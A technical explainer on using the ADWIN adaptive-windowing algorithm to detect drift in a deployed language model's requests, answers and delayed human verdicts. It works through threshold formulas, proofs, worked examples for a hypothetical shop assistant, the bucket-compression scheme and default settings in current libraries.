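# ADWIN as a monitor for shifts in a deployed model's inputs and outputs when labels are late or missing

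## What can change in a deployed model's traffic, and what can a monitor observe?

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) is an algorithm for detecting change in a stream of numbers. It keeps the longest window of recent values it can, and drops the older part once the older and newer values have clearly different averages. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced the algorithm. It was first used as a monitor on a stream of a classifier's right and wrong predictions, which exists only where somebody supplies the correct answer for each item.

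Many companies now run language models on tasks where correct answers arrive late, for only a few cases, or not at all. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, points out that a system may stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality falls. Whether ADWIN is useful in these deployments depends on which changes can happen and which of them affect numbers that someone can collect.

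### A support assistant and its three streams

A hypothetical online shop uses a language model as its support assistant. The shop puts a prompt, which is a page of standing instructions, before every customer's message. The assistant answers 10,000 requests a day. The requests form the first stream of data, and the answers form the second, a few seconds behind. The third stream consists of verdicts from people who check 2% of the answers, or 200 a day, and mark each one right or wrong. These verdicts arrive 14 days later.

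*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes a language model's traffic as a series of triples, each made up of a prompt, a response, and any feedback that follows. Xie then reduces each triple to one score, because the classical tools for detecting change work on a sequence of numbers. ADWIN does too, so the team running the monitor has to decide what to measure. They could use the length of each request, or a score that is 1 if the model refused and 0 otherwise, or one that is 1 if a checker marked the answer wrong and 0 otherwise.

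Some teams cannot measure everything they want to in a model's traffic. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) concerns an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users, where compliance rules keep developers from reading the requests, the responses or the documents behind them. A monitor there has to use indirect measurements.

### Four sources of change

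X is a request and Y is its correct answer. P(X) is the distribution of requests, P(Y) describes how common each correct answer is, and P(Y|X) describes which answer is correct for a given request.

An input shift is a change in P(X). For example, the shop opens in Spain, and the share of requests in Spanish goes from almost nothing to 15%. The right reply to any given request stays the same, but the assistant may do worse overall if its Spanish is poor.

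A prior shift is a change in P(Y) while the distribution of requests for each answer stays the same. For example, after a fire at a depot, many more customers have lost a parcel, but they write the same kinds of messages as customers who lost parcels before the fire.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, suppose the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14. A customer who asks to return shoes bought three weeks ago should now be told no instead of yes. Customers' messages stay the same, and so do the assistant's replies if nobody has updated the prompt. Only the verdicts change, and the first of them won't arrive for two weeks.

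Papers define "concept drift" differently. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses the term for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, and reserves "real" concept drift for a change in P(Y|X). *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the narrower sense given above, and adds that the usual tests check the inputs for input shift and the prediction errors for concept drift. This difference in evidence is a good reason to prefer the narrower sense.

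The kinds also overlap, as the depot fire shows. Suppose that 10% of the customers who write about a missing parcel have truly lost it and should file a claim, while the other 90% should wait. The bare message "my parcel has not come" comes from 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the sender of this message has lost the parcel:

P(lost | message) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

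"Please wait" is the better reply. If the fire raises the share of lost parcels to 40%, the same calculation gives 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.73, and "file a claim" becomes the better reply. The message's share of these requests also rises from 26% to 44%. So a prior shift usually changes P(X), and it also changes P(Y|X) unless the request determines the answer.

None of the three distributions covers a change in the assistant itself. If the provider replaces the model or a colleague edits the prompt, the same request can get a different reply even though the correct answer is the same. Xie regards this as the point where language models go beyond the older literature on drift, because the document retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy can also change.

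Such changes are common enough to plan for. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts on three occasions in 2025. It also notes that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that year degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone noticed, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. In an earlier study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. The rate was about 2.2 a year per endpoint at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes, so a team that depends on one endpoint might reasonably expect a change a year. Some of these changes may have been harmless, because the test reacts to every systematic difference,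 including a switch of hardware.

Neither the version label nor ordinary service metrics reliably show that a deployed model has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) deals with endpoints whose configuration changes under the same dated version label, where the provider does not consider the model to have changed. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) observe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that uptime and response times can look healthy while new weights, lower-precision number formats or different routing alter what the model writes.

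The four sources leave different traces in the shop's three streams:

| Source of change | Requests | Answers | Verdicts, 14 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | change | usually change | change if the assistant is better or worse at the new requests |
| Prior shift | usually change | usually change | change if some answers are harder to get right than others |
| Concept drift | may stay the same | may stay the same | change |
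| New model or edited prompt | stay the same at first | change | change if quality differs |

Concept drift, in the third row, can make the assistant wrong about a whole class of requests and show up only in the verdicts. It is also the least monitored property. Naveed and colleagues found it in two of their 94 sources, whereas shifts in inputs and outputs were among the most commonly monitored. The need for labels probably explains most of that gap.

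### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The new returns policy takes effect at midnight, so the change is sudden. The Spanish customers arrive over several months, so that change is slow. Gama and colleagues divide slow change into two kinds. In gradual drift, the old and new situations alternate until the new one prevails. In incremental drift, the data pass through many intermediate stages, as when a sensor slowly wears out. The two can look much alike in an average, and both give a detector little evidence in any one week.

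In recurring change, an earlier pattern of traffic returns. Every January the shop gets a wave of requests about unwanted presents, and every Monday it gets the weekend's delivery complaints. These are real changes in P(X), so a detector that reacts to them is working correctly, but the shop doesn't want an alarm every Monday. Naveed and colleagues list distinguishing drift that matters from seasonal variation and noise as one of the field's standing problems. Under Gama and colleagues' scheme, a single afternoon when the website is down and everyone asks the same question is an outlier, not drift, and a detector should ignore it.

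### False alarms, missed changes and delay

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the monitored average has not changed, and a missed change is a change that never triggers an alarm. When a detector does catch a change, the detection delay is the time, or the number of items, between the change and the alarm.

A crude rule shows the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. Suppose that 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong, so checkers who review 200 answers a day find 20 wrong ones on average, and that the shop raises an alarm whenever they find 30 or more in a day's batch. Chance alone then causes a false alarm about once every 61 days. If the true error rate rises to 15%, each daily batch has a 53% chance of triggering the alarm, so detection takes 1.9 batches on average.

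Six false alarms a year may be more than the staff will put up with, so the shop raises the bar to 35. False alarms become very rare, about one in three and a half years. But a batch at the 15% error rate now reaches the bar only 18.5% of the time, and the average wait grows to 5.4 batches. Missed changes grow too. If the fault lasts three days and then somebody repairs it by accident, the first rule misses it in 10% of cases and the second in 54%. (All of these figures assume that the answers are independent of one another, and the waits come on top of the 14 days.)

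Every detector with an adjustable bar has this problem in some form. Xie writes the alarm time in general as the first moment t at which a statistic computed from the scores so far exceeds a bar b. In the crude rule the statistic is the day's count of wrong answers. In CUSUM, a method from 1954 that Gama and colleagues describe, it is a running total:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − k)

CUSUM keeps a running total that never falls below zero. Each new value x_t changes the total by x_t − k, where k is an allowance, and an alarm is raised when the total exceeds a threshold. Small excesses can therefore accumulate over many days, whereas the crude rule discards them at the end of each day. A smaller allowance or a lower threshold still detects changes earlier but produces more false alarms. To detect changes earlier without more false alarms using the same method, the shop has to collect more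 information per day, which means paying people to check more answers.

A false-alarm percentage is often hard to interpret for a stream because a stream has no natural end. Gama and colleagues suggest using the average run length instead, which is the expected time between false alarms when the data doesn't change. The 61 days above is an average run length.

### When the labels arrive

A label is the correct answer for an item, or a trusted judgment of whether the model's answer was right. Label latency is the time from the prediction to its label. In *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) treat an item that never gets a label as having infinite latency, so a single scale covers most practical situations.

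Most drift detectors assume immediate labels, which are the easy case. A forecast of the next day's food sales, for example, gets its label the next day. Late labels arrive after a known or unknown lag. Gama and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts bankruptcies within a year and has to wait until the year ends to check its predictions. Partial labels cover only some of the items, normally because a person has to produce each one. Gama and colleagues see a dilemma here, because a task with plentiful correct answers would hardly need a model to predict them.

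The shop's labels are both late and partial, because 200 of each day's 10,000 answers get a verdict after 14 days and the other 9,800 never get one. Gomes and colleagues note that research on partly labelled streams had mostly assumed that the available labels arrive immediately, and had barely explored partial labelling combined with delay. If the checkers pick their 200 answers at random, the error rate among them is an unbiased estimate of the error rate among all 10,000.

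That stops being true when the model's own decisions select the labels. If the assistant handed doubtful requests to a human colleague, and the shop recorded correct answers only for those, it would have plenty of labels for hard requests and none for confident mistakes. The measured error rate would also move whenever somebody adjusted the threshold for handing over, even if the assistant's answers were no better or worse. Corrective action can distort the record too. If staff ring a customer to correct a wrong answer, the complaint that would have served as a label never arrives. Fifteen of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report problems of this kind, with labels that come late, go missing or cover a skewed selection.

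And for many uses of language models labels never arrive. Nobody goes back to establish whether a summary left out the important paragraph.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) sorts detectors by whether they need labels. It places ADWIN among the learner-based detectors, which follow the model's performance and need labels. Distribution-based detectors compare older and newer data directly and need no labels, but they are more prone to false alarms. ADWIN itself needs labels only if its input does, because its arithmetic works on any numbers within a known range. The shop could give it a label-free signal, a number computed from requests or answers without knowing the correct answer, such as a 1 for each refusal in the daily traffic and a 0 for every other response. The alarm would then come within hours or days instead of weeks. But a shift in a model's outputs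 does not by itself establish that the model performs worse, as Naveed and colleagues caution. Nor does a steady signal establish that the model performs as well as before. The refusal rate, for example, would not have moved on the night the returns policy changed.

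## How does ADWIN decide that a stream has changed?

A monitor that compares recent values with older ones needs a rule for how many values count as recent. With a window of 50 verdicts, the shop would notice a bad failure quickly but could not tell whether a rise in errors from 10% to 15% was real or just bad luck. With 5,000 verdicts it could, but old verdicts would dilute the evidence of any new fault for weeks. To choose a fixed length, the user has to guess how fast the stream will change, and Bifet and Gavaldà designed ADWIN to avoid that guess.

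### One step of the algorithm

Let W be the window and n the number of values in it. Each time a new value arrives, ADWIN goes through these steps:

1. Add the new value to the recent end of W.
2. Split W at every possible point into an older part W0, with n0 values, and a newer part W1, with n1 values. Compute the average of each part.
3. If the two averages differ by at least the cut threshold ε_cut at any split, drop values from the old end of W and raise an alarm.
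4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the shorter window until no split reaches its threshold.

The average of whatever remains is ADWIN's estimate of the stream's current average.

Suppose the shop feeds ADWIN its verdicts, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's error rate is 10% over the first 900 verdicts in the window and 30% over the last 100. There are 999 places to split the window into an older and a newer part. The split where the error rate changed gives averages of 0.10 and 0.30, a difference of 0.20. If the errors are evenly spread within each group, every other split gives a smaller difference, because one of its parts mixes verdicts from before and after the change.

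Whether 0.20 is enough for a cut depends on ε_cut, which has its own value at each split. An average of five verdicts jumps about by chance far more than an average of 500, so a split with a very short part needs a larger difference. (Testing all 999 splits after every verdict is slow, and the memory-saving version of ADWIN tests only some of them.)

### Independent values between 0 and 1

The formulas for ε_cut assume that the values are independent of one another and lie within a known range, which the user rescales to run from 0 to 1. The values need not follow any particular distribution, and their true average may change from one step to the next.

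Verdicts are already 0 or 1, but the shop would have to scale request lengths to that range by choosing a maximum and dividing by it. Too high a maximum can greatly delay detection. Suppose the typical request grows from 150 characters to 300. With a maximum of 20,000 characters, the scaled difference is 0.0075, and under the simpler of ADWIN's two formulas it would take more than 180,000 new requests, or 18 days of traffic, to trigger a cut. If the shop instead counts everything above 1,000 characters as 1,000, the difference is 0.15 and a few hundred requests are enough.

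Independence is harder to arrange, because one customer may send four messages about the same parcel and get the same wrong answer each time. If every verdict came in such a group of four, 1,000 verdicts would hold only as much information as 250 independent ones, and the correct threshold would be twice the one ADWIN computes. ADWIN would then cut on differences that arise quite often by chance.

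### The Hoeffding threshold

The 2007 paper defines the threshold in three steps:

m = 1 / (1/n0 + 1/n1)

δ' = δ / n

ε_cut = √( ln(4/δ') / (2m) )

The quantity m measures how much data a split offers for comparing its two parts. It is always smaller than the shorter part. For 900 old and 100 new verdicts it is 90, and if the old part grew to a million verdicts it would still be just under 100. It is half the harmonic mean of n0 and n1, which is 2 / (1/n0 + 1/n1), although Bifet and Gavaldà call m itself the harmonic mean and Khan and Sadaoui repeat the name in their 2026 review. A programmer who used the actual harmonic mean would get a threshold too low by a factor of √2, or 0.201 instead of 0.284 in the 900/100 example, and the guarantee against false cuts would no longer hold.

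The form of ε_cut comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value. As MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it, if each term lies in an interval of known width, the probability that the sum misses its expectation by t or more is at most

2 exp( −2t² / (sum of the squared widths) )

The difference between the averages of W1 and W0 is a sum of this kind. Each new value contributes x/n1, which has width 1/n1, and each old value contributes −x/n0, which has width 1/n0. The squared widths sum to n1 × (1/n1²) + n0 × (1/n0²) = 1/n1 + 1/n0 = 1/m. So if the true average is the same in both parts, the observed averages differ by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²). Setting this bound equal to δ' and solving for ε gives √(ln(2/δ') / (2m)). ADWIN's formula has a 4 in place of the 2 inside the logarithm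 because the original proof bounds the error of each average separately and then adds the two bounds. The larger constant raises the threshold in the example only from 0.277 to 0.284.

ADWIN divides δ by n because it tests many splits at once. If each of the 999 splits had a 0.002 chance of a false cut, the chance of at least one false cut could be far above 0.002. The probability that any of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), so limiting each split's chance of a false cut to δ/n keeps the total below δ. This is conservative, since neighbouring splits share almost all their data and tend to produce false cuts together. But the division raises the threshold only modestly, because δ' is inside a logarithm. In the example, the threshold is 38% higher than the 0.205 it would be without the division.

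ADWIN can't cut a very short window. With δ = 0.002, the shortest window it can cut has 22 values, eleven 0s followed by eleven 1s.

### Theorem 3.1 and its proof

Bifet and Gavaldà state ADWIN's guarantees in a theorem with two parts, which hold at every time step:

- **False cuts.** If the true average has been constant throughout W, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at this step is at most δ.
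- **Missed changes.** If W has a split at which the true averages of W0 and W1 differ by more than 2ε_cut, then with probability at least 1 − δ ADWIN shrinks W to W1 or to something shorter.

The chance of a false cut at one split is at most 2 exp(−2mε_cut²), which equals δ'/2, or δ/(2n), at the ADWIN threshold. There are fewer than n splits, so the total chance of a false cut is below δ/2, which proves the first part.

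The second part assumes a split where the true averages differ by more than 2ε_cut. By the same inequality, the observed difference is off by ε_cut or more with probability at most δ/(2n). Otherwise, the observed difference is greater than 2ε_cut − ε_cut = ε_cut, so ADWIN cuts.

The original 2007 proof is longer. It allots a share k of the permitted difference ε to the error in the newer average and the rest to the error in the older one, applies Hoeffding's inequality to each, and picks the k that makes the two bounds equal. *Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (Heyden, Fouché and colleagues, 2023) follows the same steps with a different inequality. With Hoeffding's inequality, these steps strictly give a bound of 4 exp(−2qε²), where q = n0n1 / (√n0 + √n1)². The 2007 proof uses m in place of q, but q is smaller than m. In the example, q is 56 and m is 90,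 so these steps support a threshold of 0.36 instead of 0.284. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference, as above, justifies ADWIN's formula without changing it.

The 2007 analysis has a second gap that is harder to close. It treats the window's length as fixed in advance, but the length depends on earlier cuts, which depended on the same data. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021) point this out in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, a study of algorithms that choose repeatedly among options with changing payoffs. They avoid the problem with a bound that holds at once for every possible window in a stream of T values. There are at most T² such windows, so they set δ to 1/T³, and their threshold adds a separate term for each part of the split.

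That rigour would slow detection for the shop. Over 10,000 verdicts, or 50 days, δ would be one in a trillion. The threshold in the example would rise to 0.50, and ADWIN would need about 2,400 new verdicts after the jump from 10% to 30% before it made a cut. Nobody running a monitor is likely to accept that delay, so in practice people use δ = 0.002, the default in the open-source library Menelaus, even though no complete proof supports it.

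Even taken at face value, the theorem gives limited guarantees. The bound on false cuts applies to a single step, and over 500 steps the bounds add up to 1, so they no longer limit the chance of a false cut. The bound on missed changes applies only to differences above 2ε_cut. With 900 old verdicts in the window, ε_cut never falls below 0.10 however many new ones arrive, so the theorem never guarantees that ADWIN will catch a 20-point rise. With 10,000 old verdicts, it guarantees that ADWIN will catch the rise after about 920 new ones. ADWIN usually cuts well before that, because an observed difference of ε_cut is enough.

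### The variance form

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the possible range of the values, so its bound is as wide for a stream that hardly varies as for one that swings between 0 and 1. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) calls such bounds "variance-blind". Values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, which right-or-wrong verdicts reach when half of them are wrong. The variance is 0.09 at a 10% error rate and about 0.01 at a 1% refusal rate, so chance moves these averages much less than Hoeffding's inequality allows for.

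Bifet and Gavaldà therefore give a second formula, which they used in their own programs:

ε_cut = √( (2/m) σ² ln(2/δ') ) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ'), with δ' = δ / ln n

Here σ² is the variance of all the values in the window. The first term, the square root, comes from treating the difference between the two averages as approximately normally distributed. If nothing has changed, that difference has variance σ²/n0 + σ²/n1 = σ²/m. The probability that a normally distributed quantity is more than z standard deviations from its mean is at most 2 exp(−z²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ' gives z = √(2 ln(2/δ')), and multiplying by the standard deviation σ/√m gives the first term. When σ² is at its maximum of 1/4, the term becomes √(ln(2/δ') / (2m)), which is the Hoeffding expression again.

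Averages of a few values don't follow a bell curve closely, and the second term compensates for that. It comes from Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of the variance as well as the range. In the form that Heyden and colleagues use, the average of n independent values with variance σ², none further than M from the mean, misses its true value by ε or more with a probability of at most

2 exp( −nε² / (2(σ² + Mε/3)) )

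Substituting m for n and 1 for M, then solving for ε, gives a value no larger than the sum of ADWIN's two terms. So if σ² were the true variance, the whole formula would be rigorous for a single split, without relying on a bell curve. But the shop has to estimate the variance from the same window it is testing. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* uses a version of Bernstein's inequality for estimated variances, which needs a larger correction term.

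Dividing δ by ln n is also looser than dividing it by n. The main justification is that the number of splits tested by the memory-saving version of ADWIN grows logarithmically with n. But that number is several times ln n, so a strict union bound would require a somewhat smaller δ'. According to Bifet and Gavaldà, Theorem 3.1 still holds for the variance form, up to the error from the normal approximation.

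The correction term shrinks as 1/m and the first term only as 1/√m, so the correction matters mainly when one part of the split is short. The variance form is also less sensitive to a badly chosen range, because σ shrinks along with the rescaled values. If the shop's request lengths vary by about 100 characters, the variance form would detect the doubling within 1,000 new requests, while the Hoeffding form needed more than 180,000.

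### 900 verdicts at 10%, then errors at 30%

For the window of 900 old and 100 new verdicts, m is 90. In the Hoeffding form, δ' is 0.002/1,000, or 0.000002, and ln(4/δ') is 14.51:

ε_cut = √(14.51 / 180) = 0.284

In the variance form, 120 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, so σ² is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, which makes δ' 0.00029 and ln(2/δ') 8.84:

ε_cut = √( (2/90) × 0.1056 × 8.84 ) + (2/270) × 8.84 = 0.144 + 0.065 = 0.210

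The observed difference of 0.20 falls short of both. As more verdicts arrive at the 30% rate, the difference stays at about 0.20 and the thresholds come down:

| New verdicts | m | Hoeffding threshold | Variance-form threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47 | 0.391 | 0.316 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.284 | 0.210 |
| 110 | 98 | 0.272 | 0.199 |
| 150 | 129 | 0.238 | 0.170 |
| 230 | 183 | 0.1998 | 0.140 |

The variance form cuts its window after about 110 new verdicts, and the Hoeffding form after about 230. At 200 verdicts a day, the variance form raises an alarm on the first day of bad verdicts and the Hoeffding form on the second. Both alarms come 14 days after the customers got the answers.

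These figures assume that the observed error rates exactly match the true ones, but real verdicts vary by chance. If the first 80 new verdicts happen to include 30 wrong answers instead of the expected 24, the variance form cuts at that point. Unusually few early errors would delay the cut.

In this example, nearly all of the gain in alarm speed comes from dividing δ by ln n instead of n, and little comes from using the variance. With δ/n, the variance form's threshold after 100 new verdicts would be 0.282, almost the same as Hoeffding's 0.284, because the correction term offsets the reduction from the smaller variance. The variance matters more when both parts are long. For 10,000 verdicts at 10% followed by 1,000 at 15%, the threshold is 0.096 with Hoeffding, 0.070 with the variance form and δ/n, and 0.050 with the variance form and δ/ln n.

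ADWIN ignores the sign of the difference between the averages, so an improvement triggers a cut too. If the error rate fell from 30% to 10%, the Hoeffding form would again cut after about 230 new verdicts. The variance form would need about 165 instead of 110, because a window full of verdicts at a 30% error rate has a larger variance. A team that only wants to hear about deterioration has to compare the averages before and after the cut and discard alarms where errors fell. It should check those averages in any case, because they show how large the change was. Heyden and colleagues note that detectors built on a hypothesis test don't measure severity, since a slight change over a long time can be as statistically significant as a severe one over a short time.

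### How much of the old window goes

The dropping rule has two versions, which lead to quite different windows. In the version that Komiyama and colleagues analyse, ADWIN discards all of W0 at once. In the example, as soon as the Hoeffding form triggers a cut, ADWIN drops all 900 old verdicts and the window's average rises from 14% to 30%.

Menelaus uses the other version, which removes the oldest elements only until every difference is below its threshold again. Actual programs remove a block of old values at a time because of how they compress the window. If Menelaus removed them one at a time, it could stop almost immediately, because a shorter W0 makes m smaller and the threshold higher. Nearly all the old verdicts would remain after the first cut. About 435 would remain once 300 new ones had arrived, and about 225 after 1,000, when the window's average would be 26%. The first alarm comes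 at the same time under both rules, but under gradual removal a single change sets off a series of small cuts, and the estimate lags behind the true rate. The guarantee in Theorem 3.1 that the window shrinks to W1 or shorter applies only to the version that discards all of W0.

A team that counts every cut as a separate incident could therefore overestimate how often its assistant breaks. Grouping alarms that occur close together would make sense.

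### After a jump and on a slope

The number of new values ADWIN needs to detect a sudden jump depends mostly on the size of the jump. If the old part of the window is very long, m is close to n1, and the Hoeffding form cuts when n1 reaches about ln(4n/δ) / (2d²), where d is the jump. A jump half as large takes roughly four times as many values to detect.

The old part of the window also has to be long enough. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, as in the crude daily rule. With 900 old verdicts in the window, m can never exceed 900, so neither form would cut however long the fault lasted, unless chance exaggerated the difference. With 10,000 old verdicts, the variance form cuts after about 1,000 new ones, or five days, and the Hoeffding form after about 5,300, or 26 days. A long quiet period therefore makes ADWIN more sensitive to small changes, which is a good reason to let the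 window grow. But a newly installed monitor can miss a fault that it would have caught if the fault had started two months later.

On a slope, there is no clean split between old and new. Say the true average rises by b with every value, and the monitor starts when the rise does. In a window of n values, the averages of the older and newer parts then differ by bn/2 wherever the split falls. The threshold is lowest at the middle split, where m is n/4 and ε_cut is √(2 ln(4n/δ) / n). The window grows until the two are equal:

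bn/2 = √( 2 ln(4n/δ) / n )

n = 2 × (ln(4n/δ))^(1/3) × b^(−2/3)

Ignoring the slowly changing logarithm, the window's length is proportional to b^(−2/3). If the slope b becomes eight times gentler, the window becomes four times as long and the total rise inside it halves. Komiyama and colleagues prove a result of the same order for their version of ADWIN.

If the shop's error rate climbs by one percentage point a day, b is 0.01/200, or 0.00005 per verdict. The formula then gives a window of about 3,700 verdicts, or more than 18 days. A rate that started at 10% would have passed 28% by the time the Hoeffding form made its first cut. If ADWIN then discarded all of W0, it would lose the older half of the window, and the remaining half would grow until the next cut.

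Komiyama and colleagues also bound the total absolute difference between the window's average and the true current average over all T steps. Up to logarithmic factors, this total grows no faster than √T for a constant stream and √(MT) for a stream with M sudden jumps. The second bound holds for jumps of any size, including those too small for ADWIN to detect, because an undetected jump must be either small compared with the noise or recent, so it can't distort the average by much for long. This is more reassuring for someone using ADWIN to estimate the current error rate than for a team waiting for an alarm, since the estimate can drift slowly upwards without any split reaching its threshold.

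## How does ADWIN keep a long window in little memory?

ADWIN becomes more sensitive to small changes as its window grows, but the basic algorithm needs a lot of memory and computation for a long window. Suppose the shop feeds ADWIN the length of every request, at 10,000 requests a day. After 100 days without a cut, the window holds a million numbers, and ADWIN must test nearly a million splits for each new request. That makes about ten billion tests a day, almost all of which repeat earlier tests with one more value.

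Bifet and Gavaldà therefore included a second version, ADWIN2, in their 2007 paper. It groups the values into buckets, stores only a summary of each bucket, and tests only the splits between buckets. The buckets form a variant of the exponential histogram, in which bucket sizes grow exponentially towards the old end of the window. The libraries that offer "ADWIN" today run ADWIN2.

### One arrival in a 14-bit window

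The 2007 paper explains the buckets with a window of 14 bits, with the oldest on the left:

1010101 | 101 | 11 | 1 | 1

ADWIN2 stores two numbers for each bucket instead of the bits. The capacity is the number of bits the bucket covers, and the content is the number of 1s among them. The capacities here are 7, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the contents are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. A bucket's content is always a power of two, and at most M buckets (2 in this example) may have the same content. Each 0 adds to the capacity of the bucket that the next 1 creates, rather than getting its own bucket.

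Suppose the next bit is a 1:

1. ADWIN2 creates a new bucket with capacity 1 and content 1. Three buckets now have content 1, which is one too many.
2. It merges the two oldest of those three into a bucket with capacity 2 and content 2. Now three buckets have content 2.
3. It merges the two oldest of these, 101 and 11, into a bucket with capacity 5 and content 4. Only two buckets have content 4, so the merging stops.

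The window is now 1010101 | 10111 | 11 | 1, with 15 bits and eleven 1s. If a test finds a change, ADWIN2 deletes the oldest bucket, which leaves 10111 | 11 | 1, with eight bits and seven 1s. (At δ = 0.002 a window of 15 values is too short for a real cut, so the deletion here only illustrates the mechanism.)

ADWIN keeps its counts exact by deleting whole buckets. Its window has no fixed length, so the window's old edge can always sit on the border of a bucket. The averages on both sides of every border are therefore exact, and the threshold formulas need no correction for compression. An ordinary exponential histogram summarises a window of fixed length, whose old edge usually falls inside a bucket. The summary doesn't record how many of that bucket's 1s lie on each side of the edge, so the total is only approximate.

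### Buckets for real numbers

For real numbers such as request lengths, the capacity of each bucket is a power of two, rather than the content as in the version for 0s and 1s, and the content is the sum of the values. Each new value gets its own bucket, and when more than M buckets have the same capacity, ADWIN2 merges the two oldest of them. For example, two requests with scaled lengths of 0.15 and 0.25 become one bucket with capacity 2 and content 0.40.

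The variance form of the threshold also needs the variance of the window, so programs that use it store a third number. AdaptiveWindows, a package for the programming language Julia, keeps a running variance in each bucket. Let S be the sum of the squared distances between a bucket's values and their average. When buckets a and b merge, the new S is

S = S_a + S_b + (n_a n_b / (n_a + n_b)) × (average_a − average_b)²

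where n_a and n_b are the capacities. For the two requests, S_a and S_b are 0 and the last term is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, which is also the result from the two original lengths. Merging loses no accuracy in the average or the variance of the window. It only removes the option of splitting the window between the merged values.

### 33 buckets for 1,024 verdicts

A window of W values needs about M log₂(W/M) buckets. With the usual setting of M = 5, a million request lengths need about 88 buckets. A window with b buckets has b − 1 borders between them, and *Dealing with Change*, a chapter in the handbook for the Java toolkit MOA (Massive Online Analysis), gives b − 1 as the maximum number of tests per pass. The million-value window therefore needs at most about 87 tests per pass instead of 999,999. Merging also takes little computation, averaging about one merge per arrival, because about every second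 arrival causes a merge of two single values, every fourth a merge of two pairs, and so on.

The memory saving matters more when a program tracks many numbers at once, which MOA's handbook describes as common in stream mining. The shop could run ADWIN on 100 signals, each with a window of a million values, and store fewer than 20,000 sums and variances in total.

Suppose the shop's checkers have delivered 900 verdicts with a 10% error rate and then 124 with a 30% error rate. With M = 5, ADWIN2 stores these 1,024 verdicts in 33 buckets:

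| Verdicts per bucket | Number of buckets | Position, with the newest verdict as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1–4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5–12 |
| 4 | 5 | 13–32 |
| 8 | 4 | 33–64 |
| 16 | 4 | 65–128 |
| 32 | 4 | 129–256 |
| 64 | 4 | 257–512 |
| 128 | 4 | 513–1,024 |

ADWIN2 can split the newest 32 verdicts at a dozen places, but the oldest 512 at only three. Beyond the newest few dozen values, a bucket t values back holds between t/10 and t/4 values. A large jump shows up within a few dozen values, so catching it early requires closely spaced recent splits. A small change takes thousands of values to show up, and by then a split that is a hundred values off makes little difference. Because the spacing grows in proportion to t, choosing M doesn't require guessing how fast the stream will change.

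In the example, the error rate rose 124 verdicts ago, but the nearest border is at 128. The newer part therefore includes four verdicts from before the rise, so its error rate is 29.4% instead of 30%, and the difference between the two parts is 0.194 instead of 0.200. That still exceeds the variance form's threshold at that split, 0.184, so ADWIN cuts.

### When did the change happen?

The split that triggers a cut gives an estimate of when the change happened. Here the estimate is 128 verdicts ago, which is off by only four. The estimate is coarser for older changes. A bucket 10,000 verdicts back covers 1,024 or 2,048 verdicts, so ADWIN could date a change there only to within five or ten days of the shop's checking.

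The start of the shortened window is a much worse guide to when the change happened. According to MOA's chapter, dropping at most one bucket per arriving item gives slightly fewer false alarms than dropping everything before the change. In the example, dropping one bucket removes 128 old verdicts and leaves 772. Programs such as Menelaus, which keep deleting buckets until every test passes, would remove two or three, depending on details of their arithmetic, and still keep more than 500 verdicts from before the change.

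Menelaus also records the position of the first value that remains in the window. A team that treated this position as the time of the change would date the fault at least two and a half days too early, and might blame a prompt update that didn't cause it. The team would do better to log the split at which the difference exceeded its threshold by the widest margin.

### Settings in current libraries

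Many programs share the code or default values of MOA's version of ADWIN. One is River, a widely used Python library formed by merging Creme and scikit-multiflow (*River*, 2021). In *Reasoning behind choosing the same bucket length for different buckets in adwin*, a discussion among River's users and maintainers, a user asked why the code reads the same length for both buckets in a merge. A maintainer found the same oddity in MOA's code, from which River's version came, and another reply said that none of the current maintainers knew that code well. The oddity is harmless because only buckets of equal size merge, but a real mistake in MOA could have reached River in the same way.

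River lets the user change five settings. Frouros' *ADWINConfig*, from another Python library, and Menelaus have the same five with the same defaults, mostly under other names:

| Setting | River | Frouros | Menelaus | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on false cuts, δ | delta | delta | delta | 0.002 |
| Items between checks | clock | clock | new_sample_thresh | 32 |
| Buckets of each size, M | max_buckets | m | max_buckets | 5 |
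| Minimum length of each part | min_window_length | min_window_size | subwindow_size_thresh | 5 |
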